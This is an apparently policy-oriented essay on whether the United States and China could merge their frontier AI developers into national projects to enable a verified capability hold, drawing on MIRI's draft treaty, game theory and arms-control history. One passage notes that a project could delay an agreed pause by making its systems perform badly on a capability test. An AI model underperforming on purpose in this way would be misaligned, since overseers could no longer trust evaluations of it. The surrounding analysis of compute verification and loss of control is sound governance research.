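Outright nationalisation would almost certainly require a new law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. At the time of the June debate, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Trump yönetimi dev şirketlere ortak mı olacak?* that planned share offerings were expected to create new trillion-dollar companies within months. Compensating the owners of companies that large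 would be a serious political obstacle.

Calls for public ownership nevertheless became common in 2026, from people with different aims. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a sovereign wealth fund. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, call for nationalization only if the two companies fail with investors. They argue that market incentives have corrupted both companies' founding promise to develop AI in the public interest.

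The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes furthest. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay in the hands of a few rich men. When readers took this as a call for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the government should use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies and pay their owners nothing. The Act's requisition power has lapsed, so his plan would need legislation from Congress, and seizure without payment would also face a constitutional challenge.

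Opponents worry about state power. Adam Thierer makes the general case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which places the proposals in a long history of calls to centralise control of powerful technologies. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks warned that nationalisation would bring Chinese-style censorship and surveillance. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected even to the government owning part of an American AI company, arguing that nobody abroad would trust the company.

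Industry leaders have treated nationalisation as a real possibility. In March Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, warned that companies which threatened white-collar jobs while refusing to work with the military would be nationalised. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

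The Trump administration has shown interest in taking shares in AI companies, but it has not proposed merging them. Trump told reporters in June that he would look into giving the public an ownership stake, and called the idea "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) cites a report that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares. OpenAI has offered the government 5% of the company and suggested that its rivals do the same, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

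A 5% stake would leave the companies competing as before. Senator Sanders's plan would come closer to consolidation, because one public fund would own a large part of three rivals and have seats on their boards. The fund would gain little when one of its companies beat another, and it could press all of them to slow down. But his list of companies leaves out Google, which Gul counts among the three at the frontier.

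Trump has also been reluctant to impose much lighter controls. In May he was about to sign an order asking developers to submit powerful models for government review up to 90 days before release. He cancelled the signing ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks argued that the delay would slow American companies against China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days and made submission voluntary. Given this retreat, his administration would need a large shock before it forced the same companies to merge.

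### Whether Beijing could merge its developers at will

The Chinese government has the legal means to compel companies to do what it wants, as Lin (2026) acknowledges in *Forged in a Knife Fight*. But he argues that it struggles to impose order on an industry of some 5,100 AI firms, whose rise owes as much to competition as to planning. If he is right, ordering a merger would be harder than many Western accounts assume.

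Competition among Chinese developers is unusually harsh. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek made permanent a 75% price cut on its V4-Pro model. Companies also poach one another's leading researchers, sometimes for millions of dollars. In a merger, they would have to share their methods with rivals that have been trying to drive them out of business.

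Provincial governments are a further obstacle. More than thirty of them back rival companies, according to Lin, and some fund companies based in other provinces. Anhui's development plan cites regional competition, not national security, as the reason for its investments. A single national project would be based in one place, so most provinces would lose the company they had funded. Putnam's point that governments must bargain at home as well as abroad therefore applies to Beijing, even though provincial officials cannot vote a treaty down.

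*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes China's system as "managed pluralism". In the words of an official slogan, the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans power stations together with datacentres. Since 2022, its East Data, West Computing programme has directed computing centres to western provinces where land and electricity are cheaper. The state also gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market through purchasing rules and tax breaks, and plans the supply of researchers through university quotas and funding.

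These programmes support several companies at once, but they also give the state much of what it would need to favour one. Officials who can direct electricity, chips and datacentre construction to the whole industry could in principle direct them to a single developer, as they do in *AI 2027*.

Beijing has also merged large companies before. In 2015 it combined the country's two main trainmakers into one group, CRRC, partly because they had been undercutting each other in foreign markets. The merger took about half a year from announcement to completion. Both trainmakers were already state-owned, whereas most of the leading AI developers are private. Combining factories is also simpler than combining research groups whose members can leave.

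Beijing has so far chosen to centralise data, as a recent reorganisation shows. The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* describes the founding of China National Data Group, which the central government supervises directly, with backing from state-owned telecoms operators and power utilities. The company is meant to pool the country's data resources, break down barriers between regions and industries, and create a single national data market. It will supply AI developers with data, but its announced role does not include merging laboratories or directing their research.

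There is no public sign that China has merged its frontier developers into a single project or plans to. A secret project is possible, but it would need so many chips and researchers that it would be difficult to hide, and the known companies are still expanding. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China begins consolidating in mid-2026, but by then the real Chinese industry was gaining competitors.

Beijing also has reasons not to consolidate its developers. Gul points out that the failure of one or two companies would not remove China from the frontier, and that having many developers makes it harder for rivals to predict where the next advance will come from. Many observers think China's government puts practical uses of AI ahead of a race to superintelligence. If so, it has even less reason to give up these advantages.

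### Who merges first

One country would almost certainly start merging its developers before the other, and the order affects how much each merger achieves. Take the five American developers and the fifteen Chinese ones that Gul names, and suppose again that each party has an independent 95% chance of complying with a hold for a year.

| State of consolidation | Parties | Chance that all comply |
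|---|---|---|
| Neither country has merged | 20 | 36% |
| Only the United States has merged | 16 | 44% |
| Only China has merged | 6 | 74% |
| Both countries have merged | 2 | 90% |

The percentages share the weaknesses of the earlier example, including the assumption that a national project is as reliable as a company, but they do show that most of the benefit comes from merging the Chinese companies. If the United States went first, it would take on the legal and political difficulties of consolidation and still face fifteen Chinese developers. China could improve the odds far more by going first, but it would be disrupting its whole industry while trying to catch up, in the hope that the United States would later do the same.

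Merging also takes time that neither side can spare. Google combined its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released Gemini, the merged group's first model, in December. Google already owned both laboratories, and no court or legislature obstructed the merger. Google released other models in between, so merging need not halt progress. Still, the eight months between the merger and Gemini's release were twice Epoch's estimate of how long open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Combining several hostile companies under a new law would probably take longer.

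A merger could also lose tacit knowledge, which staff carry in their heads and no order can transfer. The blogger jhallard raises this problem in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* A government can take over a datacentre, but it cannot force researchers to stay, and a laboratory that lost its best people during a merger could fall behind within months. The leading country therefore risks losing its lead by merging, while the follower risks falling too far behind to have anything to bargain with.

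The two governments could avoid the problem by merging their developers on an agreed timetable, with each side's next step depending on the other's last one. But that timetable would itself be a sensitive agreement about frontier AI, and they would have to negotiate it and begin verifying it while their developers were still separate. The original proposal puts merging first on the assumption that such agreements are too difficult without it.

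### Developers outside both countries

A two-party deal also depends on developers in other countries having limited capabilities. Trump said in November that the United States was leading, China was second and "there really is no third place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). The nine leading models in Artificial Analysis's September ranking all came from American or Chinese companies, which fits his claim. But Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi also train their own models, and neither the American nor the Chinese government can make them merge with other developers.

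The American companies also have staff and datacentres in other countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a merger that included it would need British cooperation or many researchers willing to move. Google also has datacentres in Europe and Asia. The US government can give orders to an American company about its foreign datacentres, but the host government can object, and the US has less power over foreign owners of similar datacentres.

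Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build datacentres abroad. His aim is to stay ahead of China, but keeping chips at home would also make it easier for the United States to take responsibility for them in a deal. It is unclear how serious the threat is. At the news conference where he made it, he said both that the government would not allow such construction and that companies could go ahead if they paid "a tremendous tax". He had not yet told his staff about the idea, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. Any new tax would also have to pass Congress, where Democrats had just won both houses.

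Open-weight models are the most difficult part of the problem, because nobody can recall them once they are released. A two-party deal would require the Chinese companies that publish many of the best ones to stop. But a developer in a third country, even one with no strong model of its own, could still download an existing model about four months behind the frontier and continue training it. A capability ceiling set more than four months behind the frontier would fail at once, since anyone could download a model above it.

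How long the hold stays useful then depends on how fast outsiders advance. If the two countries stop at today's frontier and outsiders advance at some fraction of the frontier's recent pace, outsiders will reach the ceiling after 4 months divided by that fraction. If the truly dangerous level is another 6 months of frontier progress above the ceiling, they will reach it after 10 months divided by the same fraction.

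| Outsiders' pace, compared with today's frontier | Time to reach the ceiling | Time to reach the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 months | 10 months |
| Half | 8 months | 20 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 40 months |
| A tenth | 40 months | 100 months |

The six-month margin is an assumption, and a larger margin would give more time. Outsiders would probably slow down once they passed the ceiling, because they would have no stronger model to imitate and fewer published methods to use. But they would keep acquiring chips, and their existing models could speed up their research.

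The pace of third-country developers depends mainly on computing power. A developer moving at a tenth of the frontier's effective pace would leave the two governments more than eight years, which might be enough for substantial safety research. One moving at half the pace would leave them less than two. The hold therefore depends on the United States and China keeping large numbers of advanced chips away from everyone else, or bringing the main outsiders into the agreement. If they act together, they are in a good position to restrict chips, because American companies and their suppliers in allied countries make most advanced AI chips, and China is the main alternative source. If either sold chips freely to third countries, it would shorten the hold for both.

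### The treaty that France and China did not join

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a useful comparison. The leading nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and most other countries later joined. France and China refused to join and ignored the limits, because both were still building up their arsenals and saw the treaty as a way to keep them behind.

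China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. France carried out more than 40 atmospheric tests in the Pacific between 1966 and 1974. The treaty remained in force and still achieved much of what its supporters wanted. Radioactive fallout depends on how many bombs countries explode in the open air, so most of it stopped when the two largest testers, the United States and the Soviet Union, stopped testing there.

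An agreement between two parties that account for 95% of frontier development could reduce the risk from advanced AI by much less than 95%. If a single system beyond human control could cause a catastrophe, one outside developer that passed the dangerous level of capability could cause it even if everyone else held back.

The signatories also gave up less than a capability hold would require. They continued to test underground and improve their weapons, so France and China were not going to overtake them. A capability hold would freeze the leaders while outsiders advanced. The 1963 treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but none has left. An outsider moving at half of today's pace could give both governments a reason to leave an AI hold within its first year.

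## What two national projects would have to agree

Suppose the United States and China have each merged their frontier developers, and developers elsewhere are too far behind to matter for a few years. The two governments would still need an agreement on what each project must stop doing and how the other side can check. The most detailed attempt so far is MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues. They wrote it in 2025 for a world of separate companies and wanted a halt that might last decades. Most of its rules could also serve a shorter pause between two national projects, though some would work differently.

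### Counting the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so the MIRI draft relies heavily on tracking them. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, place it in a declared site and register it with a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

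Scher and colleagues say that a datacentre with 100,000 H100s or their equivalent is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Each government could trace small clusters at home through sales records and police work, but those methods don't help if the government itself is hiding them.

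A small secret cluster is less of a threat to a hold at a high level of capability, because it would take longer to reach a higher compute limit. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach its upper limit for a training run, 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days, or more than three years if the limit were a hundred times higher. A high limit is harder to police in other ways, though.

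### Choosing where to stop

The MIRI draft measures training runs in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The country reports the run in advance, American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
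| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft would therefore have banned new training runs at a scale both countries had already reached. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

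The consolidation proposal sets a much higher limit on capabilities, allowing AI that can speed up alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that a very cautious developer might make this work, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to help might be unable to solve the hard problems quickly, and more capable ones might be too dangerous to use. Researchers would also need systems that either shared their goals or did useful work despite having other goals, and they would have to determine which kind they had.

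A higher ceiling also gives inspectors more to check. Under a low ceiling, they mainly need to check that nobody is training a large new model. If the permitted systems can do AI research, inspectors must also check what people use them for, because a project could set thousands of copies to work on a successor. Scher and colleagues consider use much harder to verify than training. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter, but models have improved a great deal since.

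### What research stays allowed

A limit on computation alone would not stop AI capabilities from advancing, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train at the start of the hold would take 10²² a little over four years later, which is the amount anyone may use without permission. The draft therefore bans or supervises research on better general training methods, ways to train a model across many scattered sites, better AI chips, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

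The boundary matters even more for a hold meant for alignment research, because many alignment methods also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's ratings to train a model to behave as people want. Alignment researchers did much to develop the method, and it became a standard way to turn language models into commercial chatbots. During a hold, each government would therefore have reason to suspect that the other's safety team was working on capabilities.

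*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) takes the MIRI draft as its model agreement and deliberately leaves open where the boundary should lie. It suggests a technical body with staff from certain member countries could check compliance, since governments would not trust each other to police themselves.

Checking research largely means keeping track of researchers. The draft provides for interviews with them, records of where former AI researchers work, and foreign auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and report that many people believe only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Consolidating developers into two national projects would make these people easier to list. A few researchers pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers could still escape notice.

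### Inspecting sites and answering a violation

Under the MIRI draft, two governments would run the Executive Council at first, and both would have to agree to any active decision. The council could order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours and could receive at most 20 such visits a year. The inspectors would need the host country's approval.

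The council would have only two members, the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, has less of this problem because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. A two-party deal has no neutral majority to overrule the suspected country. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both governments all the inspectorate's data and protecting their right to watch each other by satellite and other intelligence methods. Either government could also take the other's refusal of an inspection as a warning.

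The same difficulty affects the response to a violation. A country that suspects one can demand an explanation within five days and then go to the council, which can require closer monitoring, make the offender surrender chips or call for sanctions. If the offender sits on the council, it can veto any of these measures. The draft also allows a country to act on its own evidence, with cyberattacks or even military force as a last resort, and has the council review the action afterwards. Without such an attack, the injured government's main response would be to restart its own training.

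### Ending the hold

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that restrictions might lift once alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. The details are open to debate. Both members of the council would have to approve a change to the agreement, so either could veto a restart. A government that expected to lose the resumed race would have an incentive to say that the safety research was unfinished.

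A fixed date would avoid that veto, but it could arrive before the research was ready. Gan describes a timetable in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. The two governments would still have to agree on a test for that level, and a project could delay the pause by making its systems perform badly on the test.

A country withdrawing under the MIRI draft must give 12 months' notice and either give up its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. Neither superpower seems likely to do this after deciding that the agreement threatened its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

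*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, perhaps the closest precedent. START took nine years of intermittent negotiation. A later successor, New START, had only a month left when the two sides renewed it for five years. Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty.

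### When holding pays

Each government will keep such rules only if holding looks better than racing. In the simple game below, each side either holds or races, and each cell gives the outcome's value to the United States, then to China.

| | China holds | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold with probability p. Holding is then worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding is at least as good when p is 2/3 or more. The game is therefore a trust dilemma, in which each side does best to hold if it is confident enough that the other will too. Even if both governments preferred that both hold, they would race if each thought the other had a 60% chance of holding.

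If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Confidence in the other side then no longer helps, because a government that is certain its rival will hold back gains the most by cheating.

What can still deter it is the chance of getting caught. Suppose the other side detects a secret effort with probability d, and detection leads both sides to race, which is worth 2 to each. Cheating on a rival that holds is then worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d. Holding is worth 4, so it is at least as good when d is 1/3 or more. The required chance of detection rises quickly with the value of winning alone:

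| Value of racing alone | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 89% |

These figures assume that inspectors detect cheating early enough to cancel the cheat's advantage. If the cheat keeps a head start, so that the race after discovery is worth 3 to it instead of 2, the 33% in the first row becomes 50%. If the head start makes that race worth more than 4, even certain detection will come too late to deter it.

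### Which game the two governments are playing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by advocates of racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states care above all about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing a mistake.

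If superintelligence could defeat any army, rivals would have reason to attack a project to build it before it finished. Losing control of such a system would be disastrous for its builder, and also more likely, because gaining a decisive advantage over rivals who are also improving their AI probably requires very rapid progress. If the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. Even the winner would therefore be in danger, so a state that expected its rival to hold back would prefer to hold back as well.

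In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that enforcement might hardly be necessary, because neither side would want to cheat.

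A state may still prefer to win alone, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% confident that China would not build, a much stricter condition than 11%.

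Some of the dangers of racing are also smaller if the other side keeps the agreement. Racing makes loss of control more likely partly because developers hurry, but a state whose rival had stopped could take its time. Some states also want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". A government with that aim, or one that thought alignment was easy, might well value racing alone at more than 4.

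*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a more gradual case against racing. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the pro-racing view and changes the payoffs in three steps.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold | Race alone | Both race | Hold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pro-racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
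| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

For the first change, they point out that racing raises several risks, including nuclear war, and that solving alignment would remove only some of them. Racing also weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next. And a test that finds a system dangerous is of little use if the developer would lose too much by stopping.

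The second change reflects doubt that a small lead is worth much. A state might dominate a rival fifteen steps behind in capability but not one a single step behind, and the rival could stay close by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its datacentres. The third change adds what the two sides could gain by working together, such as better safety methods and a lower risk of war.

The game becomes a trust dilemma only at the last step. In the final row, holding is at least as good as racing if the other side holds with a probability of at least 1/3. In the row above it, holding only equals racing, and only if the other side is certain to hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as rankings, so neither figure is an estimate. But the two rows show how much the case for holding depends on the gains from cooperation, which the two governments would have to create through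 the deal itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no such opponent exists.

The disagreement is largely about facts that nobody knows yet, such as how hard superintelligence is to control and how large a lead would be decisive. Governments may judge these questions differently, and a new president or a surprising experiment could change a government's view during the hold. Designing the deal for a prisoner's dilemma would be safer, because monitoring that deters a government tempted to win alone would also reassure one that only fears being left behind. A deal that relies on trust would fail once either side was tempted.

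### How merging changes verification

A merger would make some of the checking easier. Inspectors would have fewer organisations to visit and one list of staff to keep up to date, and a government could not blame a violation on a private company it had failed to control.

However, the MIRI draft gets much of this benefit by gathering chips instead of developers. Its rules bring computing power into declared sites but let large datacentres stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors most need to know where every large cluster is, whoever owns it.

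Merging could also make checking compliance harder, because separate companies reveal a lot. They sell their models, publish research, and lose staff to competitors, and those competitors would be glad to report a rival for cheating. Much of this would stop inside a single state project. The draft protects whistleblowers and requires countries to offer them asylum, but an engineer who exposed a classified national project would be accusing the government that was supposed to protect them.

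Military involvement creates another conflict. The draft calls for the closest monitoring at datacentres that once trained frontier models, since they could do the most damage, but it gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security. If the frontier developers are companies, these will mostly be different sites. A national project that also served the armed forces would combine them, making it easiest for the government to justify keeping inspectors out of the datacentres that most needed inspection.

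The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, think arms control is rare mainly because a country must reveal enough to prove it is complying without exposing its weaknesses. Chips that reported their own use could ease this problem by replacing some inspectors. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought such chips were two to five years from being secure against a determined state, and that refitting existing chips might take another year or two.

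A merged project could also gain a lead faster if it broke the agreement. If pooling multiplied a project's computing power by two and a half, as it does in *AI 2027*, a training run that would have taken 100 days might take 40, leaving the other side much less time to notice and respond. Governments that merged their developers to make a hold possible would therefore need quicker inspections. They could reduce this risk by dividing the project's chips among sites and limiting the connections between them, but that would undo part of the merger.

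### Telling a superintelligence project from civilian AI

Katzke and Futerman think that countries could verify a ban on superintelligence without exposing many other secrets. They rely on Vaynman and Volpe's theory that arms control works best for a technology whose military form looks different from its civilian form and is not integrated into the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need the very largest datacentres, which are visible to satellites, and that nothing in the economy would depend on a system that did not exist yet.

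Satellites can reveal a datacentre but not whether its chips are serving a chatbot to millions of people or training its successor. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could fit cables too slow for training but fast enough to run finished models. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly.

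These methods work less well as AI improves. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that their claim would weaken if developers learned to train across many separate sites or needed much less computing power. If the agreement held AI at a high level of capability, the permitted systems would also be near the limit and in wide use. Much of the work towards superintelligence might then consist of running those systems to invent and test new methods, which could look like ordinary commercial use from outside.

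The claim is therefore fairly strong for a large new training run and weak for research. A national project could help by keeping its frontier work in buildings used for nothing else, and Katzke and Futerman similarly propose keeping training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. But the merged project would probably also supply AI to companies and the armed forces, and the government would save money by using the same datacentres for everything unless the deal forbade it.

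### The unequal start

The payoffs so far are for two equal countries, but one will be ahead when the hold begins. If each side stops where it is, the follower agrees to stay behind. If both stop at a common ceiling, the follower can catch up while the leader waits, so the leader gives up its lead.

Each side's starting position affects how much trust it needs. Suppose the leader expects to win a race and so values mutual racing at 3 instead of 2. If the other values stay the same, it will hold only if it thinks the follower is at least 75% likely to hold. A follower that expects to lose, and values mutual racing at 1, needs only 50%. But if that follower values a mutual hold at 3 instead of 4 because it would stay behind, it will hold only if it is certain the leader will too. A side payment that raised the value of a mutual hold from 3 to 3.5 would lower the follower's threshold to about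 67%.

The MIRI draft would largely freeze the leader's advantage. Its limits on new training apply equally to both countries, but each keeps the models it already has, and the follower could not train new ones to match the leader's best. In return, sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved. This could give China access to chips that American export controls now restrict. Sales of chipmaking machines would need both governments' consent, so the United States could still refuse to help China build its own supply of chips.

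The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for cutting below existing levels, also shows that a follower can accept a lower limit and later withdraw. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japan accepted, but nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 the government announced that it would leave.

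A common ceiling may be less stable, even though it looks fairer. Gan finds that an agreement between equally capable countries lasts only if a cheater would need a long lead to win outright. If a lead of a few weeks were enough, either country could hope to gain it secretly. A country that is well ahead has more time to react to cheating, but that extra time shrinks as the other catches up.

The leader could instead keep its technical advantage and share the benefits. It might let the follower's companies and researchers use its best permitted model without handing over the weights, or pay for joint safety research. The follower would have to trust the leader not to cut off access later, and the leader would worry that the follower might distill its AI system. In Gan's model, a hold lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development for both countries, so both can gain even if neither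 improves its position relative to the other, and they can spend part of that gain on verification.

### Three agreements from 1972

In the spring of 1972 the Soviet Union signed three arms control agreements. Two were with the United States alone. SALT I froze the number of each country's launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited their defences against such missiles. The third, the Biological Weapons Convention, was open to all countries and banned germ weapons.

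SALT I and the ABM Treaty limited objects large enough for satellites to count, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The starting positions were unequal here too. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The United States accepted the lower limit partly because it was ahead in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile. Neither country had to merge its weapons makers, and Boeing and Lockheed, which built American missiles, remained separate private companies.

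However, SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries kept adding warheads, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed frozen. A hold that capped computing power but let training methods improve would have the same gap.

The Soviet Union also broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. One radar did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, so the treaty could survive a dispute that took years to settle. An AI breakout might leave no time to settle such a dispute.

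The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding its germ weapons programme around the time the convention took effect in 1975. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a state network of institutes and factories that officials presented as civilian biotechnology. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

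The Soviet Union broke its word despite having central control of its germ weapons programme. That control helped the government hide the programme, because the same state employed the scientists, classified their work and investigated the accident. The agreements differed mainly in what foreigners could see. Missile launchers stood in the open, while a germ weapons laboratory looked much like a vaccine factory.

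A capability hold would have to cover both large datacentres and research on better training methods. Two governments could probably count large datacentres, as they could missile launchers. The research is more like the work of the Soviet laboratories, because a few hundred people could do it under a civilian name and the other side might learn of it only from someone who left.

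## How consolidation could signal a race and harden the rivalry

A government could hardly merge its country's AI developers in secret, because the companies are large and their chips, staff and money would all have to move. The rival government would see the merger and have to guess its purpose. If it guessed that the aim was to win, it would probably speed up its own AI development, and consolidation would start the race its supporters wanted to prevent. A merger could also harden the rivalry over time, because the people who run, fund and supply a national project may come to depend on winning, even if its founders wanted a pause.

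### One act, two readings

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and outsiders cannot tell which of the two a state is preparing for.

Consolidation closely fits the second condition. A government would gather the chips, put the leading researchers under one command, tighten security and shut down independent training whether it planned to stop at a safe level of capability or to win the race.

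Whether the first condition holds depends on what the rival expects of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to disarm all others easily. They also expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead would keep growing. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect the same pace of progress but think nobody will be able to control the result. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power.

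A Chinese leader who accepted the dominance doctrine would see a merger of American AI developers as an attempt to gain a lead that China could never close. One who feared extinction might hope the merger was meant to slow development, and one who expected only replacement might see it as clumsy industrial policy. Because China's response would depend on which view its leader held, Washington might not know what to expect.

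The history of the atomic bomb includes two guesses of this kind. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. One of its few pieces of evidence was that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. German scientists were studying uranium at the time, but they never came close to a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

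### What Beijing would probably conclude

A merger can make a rival more fearful even if it is no better evidence of racing than of restraint. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 60% chance that Washington is content with ordinary commercial competition, a 30% chance that it wants to win a race to superintelligence, and a 10% chance that it wants a hold. Suppose also that Washington would merge its developers 5% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in each of the other two. A merger would then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is racing from 30% to about 65%.

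After a merger, Beijing should put the chances at 13%, 65% and 22%. It now thinks the United States is more likely to hold than it did before, but it also thinks Washington is more than twice as likely to be trying to win. If China would hold only when it was at least two-thirds confident that the United States would too, as in the earlier trust dilemma, a 22% chance of a US hold is far too low.

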